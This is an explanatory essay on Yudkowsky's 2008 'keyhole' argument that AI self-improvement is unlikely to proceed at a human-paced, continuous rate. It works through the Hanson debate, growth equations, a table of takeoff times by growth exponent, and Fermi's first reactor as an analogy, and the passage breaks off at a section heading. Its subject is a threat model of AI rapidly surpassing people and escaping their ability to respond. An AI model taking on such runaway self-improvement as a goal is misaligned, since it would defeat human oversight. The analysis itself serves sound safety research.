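# The keyhole argument against continuous AI takeoff

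## What the keyhole argument claims

The keyhole argument concerns how fast artificial intelligence would improve once AI systems do the work of improving AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made it in December 2008 during a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky held that an AI redesigning itself would either run out of improvements and stall, or improve too fast for people to respond. He thought gradual acceleration over years or decades was possible in principle, but only under a narrow set of conditions, which he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

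### Takeoff, and what "continuous" means here

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, defines the end point as an AI capable enough to control the fate of civilization. It calls a takeoff "soft" if the AI improves itself over years or decades, perhaps because its learning algorithm strains the available hardware or because it has to wait for feedback from the physical world.

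The process that would drive a takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion" (Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrites its own source code, but the argument does not require this. A laboratory whose models design their successors has the same loop, provided the better model then does the next round of research. Yudkowsky uses FOOM, a sound effect and not an acronym, to mean self-improvement so fast that people cannot respond while it happens.

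In this debate, a continuous takeoff is one that speeds up gradually, so that each faster period follows a slightly slower one. In mathematics, a continuous curve only has to be unbroken, so it can still climb from near zero to the top of the graph in an afternoon. The opposite of a continuous takeoff is one with a discontinuity, a jump well above what one would predict by extrapolating past progress. Researchers measure these jumps in years. A ten-year discontinuity is an advance over the last system that would have taken ten years at the earlier rate of progress.

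Older texts use "soft" or "slow" to mean continuous and "hard" or "fast" to mean the alternative, which confuses speed with continuity. A takeoff could finish within a month and still be continuous if progress was only a little slower the month before. Yudkowsky's 2008 conclusion is mostly about duration, so inferring "not continuous" from "not over years or decades" requires a further reason to expect jumps.

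### The argument in the 2008 posts

Yudkowsky made the argument in "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December and "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December. He began by sorting the causes of human progress into layers. Natural selection built the brain, and the brain's algorithms do the thinking. People used those algorithms to develop methods of discovery, such as science, then to learn particular facts, such as how gravity behaves, and then to build things, such as bridges. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but people have never used the things they built, including computers, to redesign the brain.

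Now give an AI the job of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. It looks like any other programming task, except that the AI keeps its own memories by the old method and can install the new one in itself. The AI's product becomes part of the machinery that makes the next product. From there the reasoning goes in five steps:

1. A process of constant ability gives smooth progress. Natural selection worked at roughly constant strength, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains have stayed about the same for the last ten thousand years, and technology has grown exponentially or a little faster.
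2. Recursive self-improvement closes a loop that used to be open. The rate of progress now depends on how good the AI already is, so the equation that described the old progress no longer applies.
3. Most equations with a closed loop of this kind either level off quickly or blow up.
4. Only a few of them give change over years or decades. For that, returns have to diminish at just the right rate, neither so quickly that the process stalls nor so slowly that it runs away.
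5. There is no particular reason for an AI to meet that condition, so a continuous takeoff is unlikely.

Yudkowsky illustrated the second step with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, while one who buys more bonds with it earns compound interest. The example shows clearly how the equation changes, but it fits poorly with the third step, because compound interest does not stall or explode. The investment keeps growing by the same percentage every year, and whether that seems slow or fast to a person depends on the interest rate.

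So the third step has to rest on something about AI in particular. Yudkowsky argued that progress had already been exponential while the brains doing the work stayed fixed. If the brains improve too, the feedback passes through several layers, each of which compounds or holds back the ones above it, and he saw no reasonable way for that to produce progress at a human-looking pace. He pointed to real programs that had stalled. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster, can rewrite itself, gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, and then never improve again. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, found better rules for finding rules, used them to make a few more changes to itself, and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought both stalled because they were far weaker than the people who had written them. He had no example of software that had improved explosively,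 so the claim that a stronger program would do so is an inference.

Hanson objected to the same step on economic grounds. He replied that growing economies are full of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that dozens of such factors develop together. Their combined effect is usually exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. In a model that includes only two factors that help each other and omits the rest, including diminishing returns, growth can accelerate to infinity. For a real FOOM, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it, and Hanson did not think Yudkowsky had shown that.

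Yudkowsky's confidence varied within a few paragraphs. He was tempted to say that history had ruled out the keyhole, but then acknowledged "small conceivable loopholes". One was that all the curves might change shape just past the point people know about. The other was that intelligent design of minds might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. He also doubted that anyone could solve equations like these and get a description of a real self-improving AI.

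Yudkowsky also gave other reasons to expect a fast takeoff. "Hard Takeoff" lists several possible sources of sudden progress: an AI that suddenly acquires thousands of times more hardware, a design that becomes far more powerful once the last missing part is in place, and an insight that makes a whole class of problems easy. In "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", a post of 9 December 2008, he noted that one such reason could be enough for a hard takeoff even if the others failed. If the keyhole argument is wrong, a discontinuity could still come from one of these. They also involve jumps, which a conclusion about how long takeoff lasts does not cover.

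### The human timescale

In a comment on "Hard Takeoff," a reader objected that someone who cannot predict the course of a takeoff cannot justifiably call one particular course unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that these are different problems. Predicting where an asteroid will go requires precise calculation, but estimating how small a region it has to pass through to hit the Earth requires much less precision.

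The same reply has a broader version of the argument, which Issa Rice's wiki reproduces in its entry *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*. Yudkowsky wrote that people mistake the conditions they live in for normal ones, and he used temperature as an example. Most of the universe is far colder than the Earth's surface, and the inside of a star is far hotter, so a forecast that a randomly chosen place will be unlivable sounds dramatic but is nearly always right. He argued that the same is true of timescales. Days, years and decades matter to people because of how long they live and how fast they think, and he saw no reason to expect an AI to develop at that speed. He summarized the whole analysis as "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole."

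*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* argues that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. Processors running at two billion cycles a second complete about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and the paper treats the range between those figures as narrow. Yudkowsky called such a forecast an "antiprediction" because it sounds bold only to people who give too much attention to a small part of the possibilities, like a man who puts his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he will either win or not.

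The target's narrowness depends on the scale used for comparison. It runs from a week to a century, a little under four powers of ten. Yudkowsky compared it with the range from the Planck time, the shortest duration to which physicists usually attach a meaning, to the age of the universe. That range covers about 61 powers of ten, and if each is equally likely, the target gets about 6 percent of the total probability. But no computer improves itself in a Planck time. On a scale from one second to a million years, the same target takes up more than a quarter. The comparison with temperature has the same weakness, because it works for a place picked at random and an AI's speed won't be picked that way. People will build the first such systems, run them on hardware they have made, and for a while do much of the research alongside them.

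Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story", and others found two more problems. A commenter on LessWrong, in *An AI might go from infrahuman to transhuman in less than a week?*, pointed out that the reasoning supports "less than a week or more than a century", and that choosing the first takes further evidence. Yudkowsky's post argues that a faster AI would overtake one that needed more than a century, but this works only if some AI would take less than a week. Hanson replied a day after the post that the size of the universe doesn't show how easy it is to find a long series of large improvements to a mind.

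On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a takeoff within a week, and that a two-year takeoff would be enough to support it. Two years is well within the range of a week to a century, and would probably count as soft by LessWrong's definition. Yudkowsky seems to have cared most about defending the claim that AI would advance faster than people could react. He could give up the stronger claim, that takeoff would fall entirely outside the human timescale, without losing the practical warning.

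### The narrow range and the limited record

In all these passages the keyhole is a narrow range of conditions that a process has to satisfy. People also describe the argument as if the keyhole were a hole that observers look through, so that they see only a short and unusual stretch of progress and may miss a coming break. This point about observers is in the 2008 posts too, as a corollary. Straight after the sentence about the keyhole, "Hard Takeoff" has the line "Our present life is no good indicator of things to come."

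The narrow-range claim is that a continuous takeoff is unlikely because only a small range of conditions produces one. The separate limited-record claim is that smooth progress so far is weak evidence about how progress will go once AI does the research.

Yudkowsky made his fullest case for the limited-record claim in "The Weak Inside View", published on 18 November 2008, two weeks before the keyhole posts. He argued that a trend is only as dependable as the causes that produce it. He did not object to extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, from 2008 to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be doing the work. But extending it to a time when minds a million times faster do the engineering, he argued, assumes that the result stays the same after its cause has changed. When the causes change, he thought the best anyone could do was to reason about the new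 ones and accept loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here".

Hanson trusted the record of past growth more. He saw animal brains, humans, farming and industry as a series of growth spurts, and expected the next one to bring an economy that doubled every week to every month. Still, he gave a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose progress changes so completely when AI takes over the research that the old trend is useless, but every round of improvement has to wait for a new chip factory. A wide range of conditions might then give a takeoff lasting a decade or more, and only the limited-record claim would hold. Or suppose very few conditions allow a gradual takeoff, but laboratories have measured the returns to AI research for years and those returns stay the same when AI does the work. The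 record would then be a good guide to whether progress would stall or explode, and might even show that the real conditions lay inside the keyhole.

Different evidence bears on each claim. The narrow-range claim is about how outcomes depend on conditions, so the relevant evidence is how growth models behave and where real values fall in them. This includes the returns to AI software research, the time each cycle of the loop takes, and the way a small change in conditions started a chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor. The limited-record claim is about whether a trend continues when its causes change. Evidence on this includes the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the progress of programs in chess, Go and image recognition, and what has happened to AI progress as AI has begun to help with the research, at first only a little. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he could not think of a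 historical case in which a trend had conflicted with an argument about its causes and one of them had clearly proved right.

The claims are also in tension with each other. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not meet diminishing returns soon, because evolution had met none on the way to the human brain. His defence would be that he was using history to judge how hard minds are to improve, not to extrapolate a rate. That is a fair distinction, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* made it a method by asking researchers to look for the underlying returns rather than for similar-looking events. But his evidence from evolution comes from blind search, and his second loophole was that deliberate design might be different. If a change of cause makes old trends unreliable, it also weakens his inference from evolution to AI.

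By 2013 Yudkowsky was also presenting a case for the middle outcome. He distinguished three positions by how much an AI gains from reinvesting its abilities in itself: "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion". Combustion is close to a continuous takeoff. On this view, the world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they produce, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so a single AI would add little to it. AIs would do a small share of the thinking at first and more as they became cheaper, and growth would rise gradually to a rate at which people still had some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson and continued to defend the explosion, but he described the three positions as points along a spectrum.

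Yudkowsky thought a gradual takeoff needed finely tuned conditions. In the wiki that supplied the name "narrow window argument", Rice recalls the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano saying something like the opposite, that people who describe the process mathematically typically get a soft takeoff. Rice doesn't explain the discrepancy, but mentions a model with one additional parameter, in which takeoff is continuous over a large range of that parameter's values.

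## Moore's law when the researchers run on the computers

Yudkowsky described the keyhole mostly in words, but in "Sustained Strong Recursion" he wrote down an equation for a closed loop and solved it. The post dates from December 2008 and is reprinted in his book with Hanson. In it he worked out what would happen to Moore's law if the engineers who design computer chips ran, as software, on the chips themselves. With one small generalization, we can use the same equation to measure how narrow the keyhole is.

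### Engineers who use computers

One of the blog's readers, Tim Tyler, had repeatedly pointed out that chip engineers already use computers to design chips. On his view, Moore's law was recursive self-improvement that had gone on for decades without getting out of control. Yudkowsky responded with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, or were given sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that the pace of chip improvement would hardly change, with a doubling time of seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. If so, the feedback loop exists but is weak, because computing power isn't the main thing that limits the engineers.

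A reader who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel disagreed. Chip design relies heavily on simulation, and the reader estimated that design cycles shorten roughly in proportion to increases in computing power. On that estimate, computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, but much of the physical experimentation behind new manufacturing processes would not speed up. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how much Intel relied on physics simulations.

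Yudkowsky had said that if the loop was strong, it might well be the main reason why Moore's law was exponential. In that case, Moore's law was a strong feedback loop that ran for decades at a pace people could follow, which is the outcome he thought unlikely in the keyhole argument. It is an imperfect counterexample because human engineers were still doing the thinking at human speed. The loop also depended on more than its own output, since research budgets rose greatly, as the later LessWrong essay *Why AI may not foom* points out.

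### Engineers who run on them

To make the feedback loop clearly strong, Yudkowsky imagined an economy in which the engineers, their customers and their investors are all software copies of human minds, running on the chips that their factories produce. Their robots speed up along with the chips, and everything else about the economy stays the same.

While human engineers do the work, computer speed s grows with time t as

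s = e^t

Here, one unit of time is how long speed takes to grow by a factor of e, roughly 2.7. If chip speed doubles every eighteen months, one unit is 26 months.

The curve might show chip speed growing exponentially with calendar time, which Yudkowsky expressed as the number of times Mars has gone round the Sun, or with the time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting. As long as researchers work at a constant speed, the two readings agree on every data point, so measurements of past chips can't be used to tell which is right. Yudkowsky preferred the second because progress is caused by researchers rather than by the orbit of Mars. This is a small-scale example of the limited-record claim, because the two hypotheses fit the whole record equally well but give very different forecasts once the researchers speed up.

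Now put the engineers on the chips and call the time they have experienced y. After y units of work they have chips of speed e^y. Since they run on those chips, their own time passes at that rate:

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. Computer speed is then 1/(C − t). If the equation held throughout, both y and computer speed would go to infinity as t approached the finite date C. This is called singular growth.

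The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. The series adds up to 36 months. If the chips improve continuously instead of in one step per doubling, the total falls to 26. The sum is finite only because each round is so much shorter than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that singular growth is impossible unless the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero.

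Known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, and Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He also thought it left out the interesting part, because it makes the engineers faster but not smarter, and he expected that somebody would soon start altering the copies to raise their intelligence. He used the scenario as a contrast with today's Intel, where he guessed that getting chips from six doublings ahead would not change much. If the engineers ran on those chips, their whole economy would move 64 times faster as seen from outside.

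Yudkowsky also considered a version of the example with an obstacle. Suppose that with human engineers, chips would have stopped improving in 2020 and started again only after a hard-won breakthrough in 2030. The software engineers would need the same ten years of work, measured in the time they experience. If they had moved onto the chips in 2008, they would have gone through eight doublings before reaching the obstacle and would be running 256 times as fast. The ten years of work would then take about two weeks of calendar time, a pause that an outsider might not notice. Physical limits would still end the process at some point, but Yudkowsky believed they were very high.

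Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also asked what "recursive" meant. If it meant accelerating growth, one would have to show that a given scenario was recursive. If it meant a loop of factors that help one another, one would have to show that the loop accelerates, because some don't. Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and said that adding a recursion means replacing a process that follows y = F(t) with one that follows dy/dt = F(y), so that progress depends on what has already been achieved instead of on time.

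He added that this need not lead to an explosion, and that with less than proportional returns the version with the loop would be slower than the original. The second claim is not true in general. For example, y = √t has strongly diminishing returns. Closing the loop gives dy/dt = √y, and if y starts at 1 the solution is (1 + t/2)², which is always ahead of √t and by a growing margin. Such diminishing returns slow the acceleration but don't stall the process. It stalls only if the improvements run out, as they did for the optimizing compiler that could speed itself up only once. A considerable range of returns therefore produces neither a stall nor an explosion, and the narrow-range claim is about the size of that range.

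### Measuring the keyhole

A simple equation covers the cases in between:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the AI's capability, k sets the pace at the start, and p is the growth exponent, which determines how much a gain in capability speeds up the next gain. When p = 1, an AI that is twice as capable adds capability twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as the AI improves, and if p is above 1, it rises and growth is singular. For Yudkowsky's engineers, p = 2, because their speed is s = e^y and so ds/dt = e^y × dy/dt = s².

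Suppose k is 0.7 a year and A is 1 when AI takes over the research, so capability is then doubling about once a year. The table gives the time for the first tenfold gain and for the hundredfold gain after it.

| Growth exponent p | A from 1 to 10 | A from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 years | 81 years |
| 0.9 | 3.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.1 | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
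| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 | 1.3 years | 52 days |

If a soft takeoff means that the hundredfold gain takes one to ten years, p can range from about 0.91 to 1.45.

Growth is exactly exponential only at p = 1, and even the smallest departure from that value changes what happens in the long run. In that sense the keyhole has no width. But people who worry about takeoff want to know how long they will have, and small departures change that little. At p = 1.1 the equation reaches infinity about fourteen years after the start, and the hundredfold gain still takes more than four years. No row of the table contains a discontinuity. Growth at p = 2 is as smooth as at p = 0.5, but it leaves people much less time.

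Yudkowsky wrote that only the right law of diminishing returns would get an AI through the keyhole. *Why AI may not foom* illustrates such a law by sorting possible improvements to an AI's software into tiers, each of which doubles its quality. If each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, the AI, now twice as good, finishes it in the same time as before, and growth is exponential. The range from 0.91 to 1.45 means that each tier takes between about 1.5 and 2.1 times as much work as the last. At p = 0.5, each tier takes 2.8 times as much work. The engineers on the chips never meet harder tiers, since every doubling takes eighteen months of their own time. A factor between 1.5 and 2.1 is a real restriction, but it doesn't seem narrow enough to require fine tuning.

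The test is an illustration, and its result depends on its inputs, including k. If capability were already doubling every five weeks when AI took over (k = 7), the soft range would be roughly 0.46 to 0.91. If it were doubling every ten years (k = 0.07), the range would be 1.45 to 2.11. Changing k moves the keyhole a long way, but its width stays near 0.5.

The definition of "soft" matters more. Yudkowsky's estimate of the human timescale ran from a week to a century, which widens the range to 0.46 to 2.65 with k back at 0.7. The engineers in his own runaway example, whose chips double every eighteen months of their own time, would need about eleven weeks to go from 10 to 1,000. That is much too fast for a government to respond, but still within the range he expected an AI to miss.

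The probability that the exponent p lies between 0.91 and 1.45 depends on which values are considered likely. It is 18 percent if all values from 0 to 3 are equally probable, and about two thirds if all values from 0.8 to 1.6 are. Both of these wider ranges are arbitrary, and only estimates of the real returns to AI research can replace them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses such estimates and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

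Capability also has no natural unit. Suppose two researchers track the same AI systems over the same years, but one scores them by A and the other by the square of A. The second will find that the soft range runs only from about 0.96 to 1.22. If a third researcher uses the logarithm of A, the case p = 2 becomes dy/dt = e^y again. The apparent width of the keyhole depends on the scale, even though events happen on the same dates for all three researchers, so a claim that the keyhole is narrow means little without a stated measure of capability.

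### Negative feedback

When Yudkowsky first posted the keyhole passage, the commenter Phil Goetz called it the most important and controversial claim in the post and asked for better support. Goetz found it convincing only if nothing in the process counteracts the acceleration, and he thought something usually does. He argued that people who keep studying a single subject get logarithmic returns, so they need exponentially growing resources to maintain a constant output. He gave the manufacture of faster chips as an example.

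Yudkowsky asked him for a plausible brake other than diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky believed the history of brain evolution had nearly ruled out. Yudkowsky's own example was paperwork. He wrote that human economies would probably grow faster if governments, companies and universities did not pile it up whenever times were good, but that they do so because people are stupid and have conflicting incentives, and an AI would have neither problem. He also asked why an AI that ran into some other brake wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism".

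Goetz compared this to a tribesman hearing about good government and supposing that it will solve every problem. As societies become more capable, they also become more complicated, until their members are again not quite clever enough to foresee the effects of their actions. He expected the same of AIs. He also thought nobody could settle the matter by intuition. He did not object to calling a FOOM probable, but he wanted equations with specific numbers to support "almost inevitable".

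Tasks that can't be sped up limit progress, however intelligent the researchers are. *Why AI may not foom* describes a programmer who spends 5 percent of the working day looking through code. A tool that made this instantaneous would speed the programmer up by only about 5 percent, because the other tasks would take as long as before. Suppose that in Yudkowsky's example, too, a fixed share of the work on each new chip keeps its old pace, perhaps because it depends on a chemical process. Speed then settles into ordinary exponential growth instead of going to infinity, with a doubling time equal to that share of eighteen months. Chips end up doubling in speed every 27 days if the slow share is 5 percent, and every nine months if it is half. The rise from 10 to 1,000 never takes more than ten years, but it takes at least a year whenever the slow share is more than about 8 percent, so by this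 measure nearly the whole range of possible shares gives a soft takeoff.

Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection by stipulating that the robots speed up along with the chips. He also noted that if sensors and manipulators were the limiting resource, their rate of progress should go into the equation instead. The slow share of the work would probably shrink too, because an AI that kept having to wait for experiments would have a strong reason to look for ways to simulate them, much as Intel's engineers did. If it kept succeeding, growth would accelerate again. Goetz was right that the intuition behind the keyhole assumes no lasting brake on growth. But a brake would have to last while a very capable system worked to remove it, and whether it could depends on the kind of brake. Political decisions can't remove physical limits, such as the time a chemical reaction takes.

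Another reader raised absolute limits, such as Claude Shannon's limit on how fast information can pass through a channel without error. Yudkowsky agreed that limits exist, but said that if they lie far above human ability, they affect only where an AI's improvement stops. He would count his prediction as confirmed long before an AI came near them.

### The asteroid Apophis

Goetz had also responded to the end of "Hard Takeoff", where Yudkowsky warned that real life would contain jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and that the loop would amplify even small irregularities. Goetz wrote that without quantitative predictions, Yudkowsky could not say that a FOOM might take an hour or a day but not six months.

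Yudkowsky again answered that judging the size of a target takes less precision than predicting a path. He had in mind the asteroid Apophis, and the target was the "keyhole" it must pass through to hit the Earth. Astronomers use the word for a small region of space near a planet. An asteroid that passes through this region on one visit will strike the planet on a later one.

The answer is logically sound, since people often put low odds on an outcome without knowing which of the others will occur. But astronomers estimate the odds of a collision by comparing the size of the keyhole, which they get from orbital mechanics, with the spread of paths the asteroid might take, which they get from the errors in their observations. For AI, a test like the one above gives a rough idea of the keyhole's size, but Yudkowsky had no estimate in 2008 of the spread of plausible growth exponents. A keyhole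 half a unit wide is a tiny target if p could be anything up to 20, and a large one if p is almost certainly close to 1.

Another reader suggested that a lower bound on the growth curve might be enough to show that a FOOM was inevitable. Establishing a lower bound would still require numbers, but it would be much easier than predicting the curve and would fit Yudkowsky's preference for rough conclusions.

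Goetz had a second complaint, which he repeated under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* a week later. He had argued that the escalation up to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, because humans would do all the early work and AI would depend on the human economy for some time afterwards. Yudkowsky kept answering that the escalation must eventually become much faster. Goetz pointed out that both could be true. The table supports him. The first tenfold gain takes more than a year at every exponent listed, because human researchers set the initial pace. Across those exponents, the time for the first gain varies by a factor of less than five, while the time for the hundredfold gain that follows varies by a factor of more than five hundred. People living through the first stage would therefore have some warning, but they would have to measure progress quite carefully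 to know which kind of second stage to expect.

### "Flatline or FOOM"

A later comment on "Hard Takeoff" objected to the equation just before the keyhole sentence, dy/dt = my. The commenter wrote that the multiplier m can have any value, so there is no special keyhole value and no line between fast and slow, and "flatline or FOOM" is a false dichotomy. Yudkowsky's bond example in "Sustained Strong Recursion" also shows that exponential growth can be slow. An investor who reinvests 80 percent of the interest on a 5 percent bond in more bonds doubles the money only about every seventeen years. *Why AI may not foom* adds the example of rabbit populations, which also grow exponentially at a pace people can keep up with.

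The essay then uses plain exponential growth for a forecast. Suppose that in 2080, after eighty years of research, an AI becomes as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. It then adds one year's worth of progress a year to a stock of eighty, so its software grows by a little over 1 percent a year and takes about 58 years to double. The example shows that exponential growth can be harmless, but the doubling time depends almost entirely on the choice of unit. Doubling an AI's quality will take about as long as all the earlier research if quality is measured in years of research. But if those eighty years had brought the field to a point where capability doubled every year, an AI that merely matched the researchers would keep doubling every year.

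The best reply to the objection is that Yudkowsky was describing "a whole chain of differential equations", one for each layer from the brain's algorithms up to the things people build, rather than a single exponential. He never wrote the chain out. *Why AI may not foom* tries a version with two layers, cognitive ability c and a stock m of knowledge about how to improve it, each growing at a rate proportional to c times m. Running it with various constants produced a sudden and extremely sharp takeoff. This happens because c and m soon rise in a fixed ratio, so the growth rate of c is in effect proportional to c², as in the earlier case p = 2.

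The result changes if the layers feed each other without multiplying. If c grows in proportion to m alone, and m in proportion to c alone, each layer still drives the other, but the pair grows exponentially at a steady rate. So a closed loop through several layers does not by itself lead to an explosion. That depends on whether the layers multiply, and how strongly. If each layer's growth depends on the product of c and m, each raised to the power 0.6, p is 1.2, which is inside the soft range of the test. This reply therefore gives some reason to expect an exponent above 1, but it does not restore the choice between flatlining and FOOM.

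### Birds, gases and Engelbart's tools

Hanson objected mainly to what AI was being compared with, and less to the equations. He wrote that almost anything can look completely new or familiar, depending on which features one picks out. Growth through one channel had opened up other channels before, and he thought one had to ask how closely those cases resembled an AI that gets smarter and can then change its own design in more and better ways.

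Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. Engelbart led a team that did this for years, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought this setting was about as favourable to runaway improvement as any in history. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. In Hanson's view, good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and most bursts of mutual improvement soon run out. He counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

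Yudkowsky answered that earlier growth had lacked the kind of feedback that matters. He compared extrapolating from it to an AI that rewrites its own basic algorithms with extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere. Hanson would not be addressing the argument if he extended old trends using a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop. Yudkowsky added that Engelbart's inventions had not made his team much faster at inventing, so their gains barely compounded.

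The bird example shows how a trend can fail, but people know that a bird cannot fly in space because they understand lift and can work out what a wing does as the air gets thinner. Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of what happens to research when the researcher can redesign itself. He could show that the loop was new, which was enough to make the old growth rates unreliable. To show that growth would miss the middle range, he also needed to know how strong the loop was. He conceded this in his answer about Engelbart by treating feedback as a matter of degree. Hanson noticed the problem, and said in his last comments in the exchange that he could not tell where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one, and did not see how to apply a definition from a very simple model to more realistic ones.

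## The first nuclear reactor and its critical point

A nuclear chain reaction is a feedback loop whose strength physicists can express as one number. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to argue that a feedback loop can change its behaviour completely while people strengthen it in small, even steps. He made the argument in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November 2008, a week before the keyhole posts. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942.

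### Fifty-seven layers

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other uranium atoms. Fermi's team stacked graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium, into a pile shaped roughly like a doorknob. Some neutrons escaped through the surface, and the graphite and impurities absorbed others. As the pile grew, a smaller share of the neutrons escaped.

The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. (This k is unrelated to the k in the last section's growth equation.) If k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows. If k is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady, and physicists call the pile critical.

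Yudkowsky compared k = 0.9994 with k = 1.0006. The two values differ by about a tenth of a percent, but the difference compounds because each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by k. If two piles with these values each start with a thousand neutrons, then after 10,000 generations the first has two or three left and the second has about 400,000.

In Yudkowsky's account, Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, the team withdrew the last control rod, a strip of neutron-absorbing cadmium, in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. Fermi's own report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*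 (Fermi 1952), gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium out, so perhaps the rod was still partly in on the first day.

Yudkowsky argued that someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster. The case does at least show that steady increases in an input can hide a threshold in the output, since the 57th layer of bricks looked no different from the 56th.

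But the pile crossed the threshold without a jump. Just below k = 1 the reaction dies away slowly, and just above it the reaction grows slowly. Crossing the threshold changes where the pile ends up but only slightly changes how fast it gets there. Above the threshold, growth is exponential, which is the p = 1 case of the power-law equation. By the definition used for takeoff, the reaction in Fermi's pile was continuous throughout.

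### Predicting the critical layer

Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own, so even a small pile produces a signal. Each of these neutrons starts a chain that soon dies out. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a handbook for reactor staff, gives an example with k = 0.6. If 100 new neutrons enter in every generation, the total settles at 250, because 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. In general, the pile multiplies its natural supply of neutrons by 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.986, the multiplier is about 71. The neutron count can therefore be used to estimate k long before the pile is critical.

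The neutron count heads for infinity at the critical point, and it's hard to judge from a steepening curve where that will happen. The inverse of the count falls to zero at the same point, which is much easier to extrapolate. Every night Fermi's team put a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. The squared radius corrects for the pile's size, because the activity would grow in proportion to it even if the material would only just replace its neutrons in an infinitely large pile.

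| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the first two readings reaches zero at about layer 49. A line through the readings at layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and a line through the last two readings reaches it at layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The early estimates erred on the safe side by putting the critical point too early, and they improved as the pile grew. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a history based on interviews with the participants, Fermi could predict the critical point almost to the exact brick several days ahead.

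He could not have done this from the earlier calculations alone. The team had built thirty smaller piles to measure the materials, but the estimates were still off. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the experiments had probably put the multiplication factor too low by 0.003 or 0.004, an error at least five times the amount by which the finished pile's factor exceeded 1. The team knew from theory what to plot, but they could learn when to stop only from the nightly readings.

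The last layer of bricks did not start the reaction either, because the team kept cadmium strips in the pile during construction, and any one strip was enough to hold the finished pile below critical. They took the strips out once a day to check how close the pile was to critical. After laying the final layer on 1 December, they measured the activity, locked the strips in place and left the start for the next day.

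The pile is poor evidence for the limited-record claim that past output tells us little, because Fermi used the record up to layer 54 to make a good forecast of what would happen at layer 56. The forecast worked because neutrons behave the same way on both sides of the threshold, whereas Yudkowsky worried that the causes of trends would change. The pile is still good evidence that a steady input can mislead.

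### Delayed neutrons

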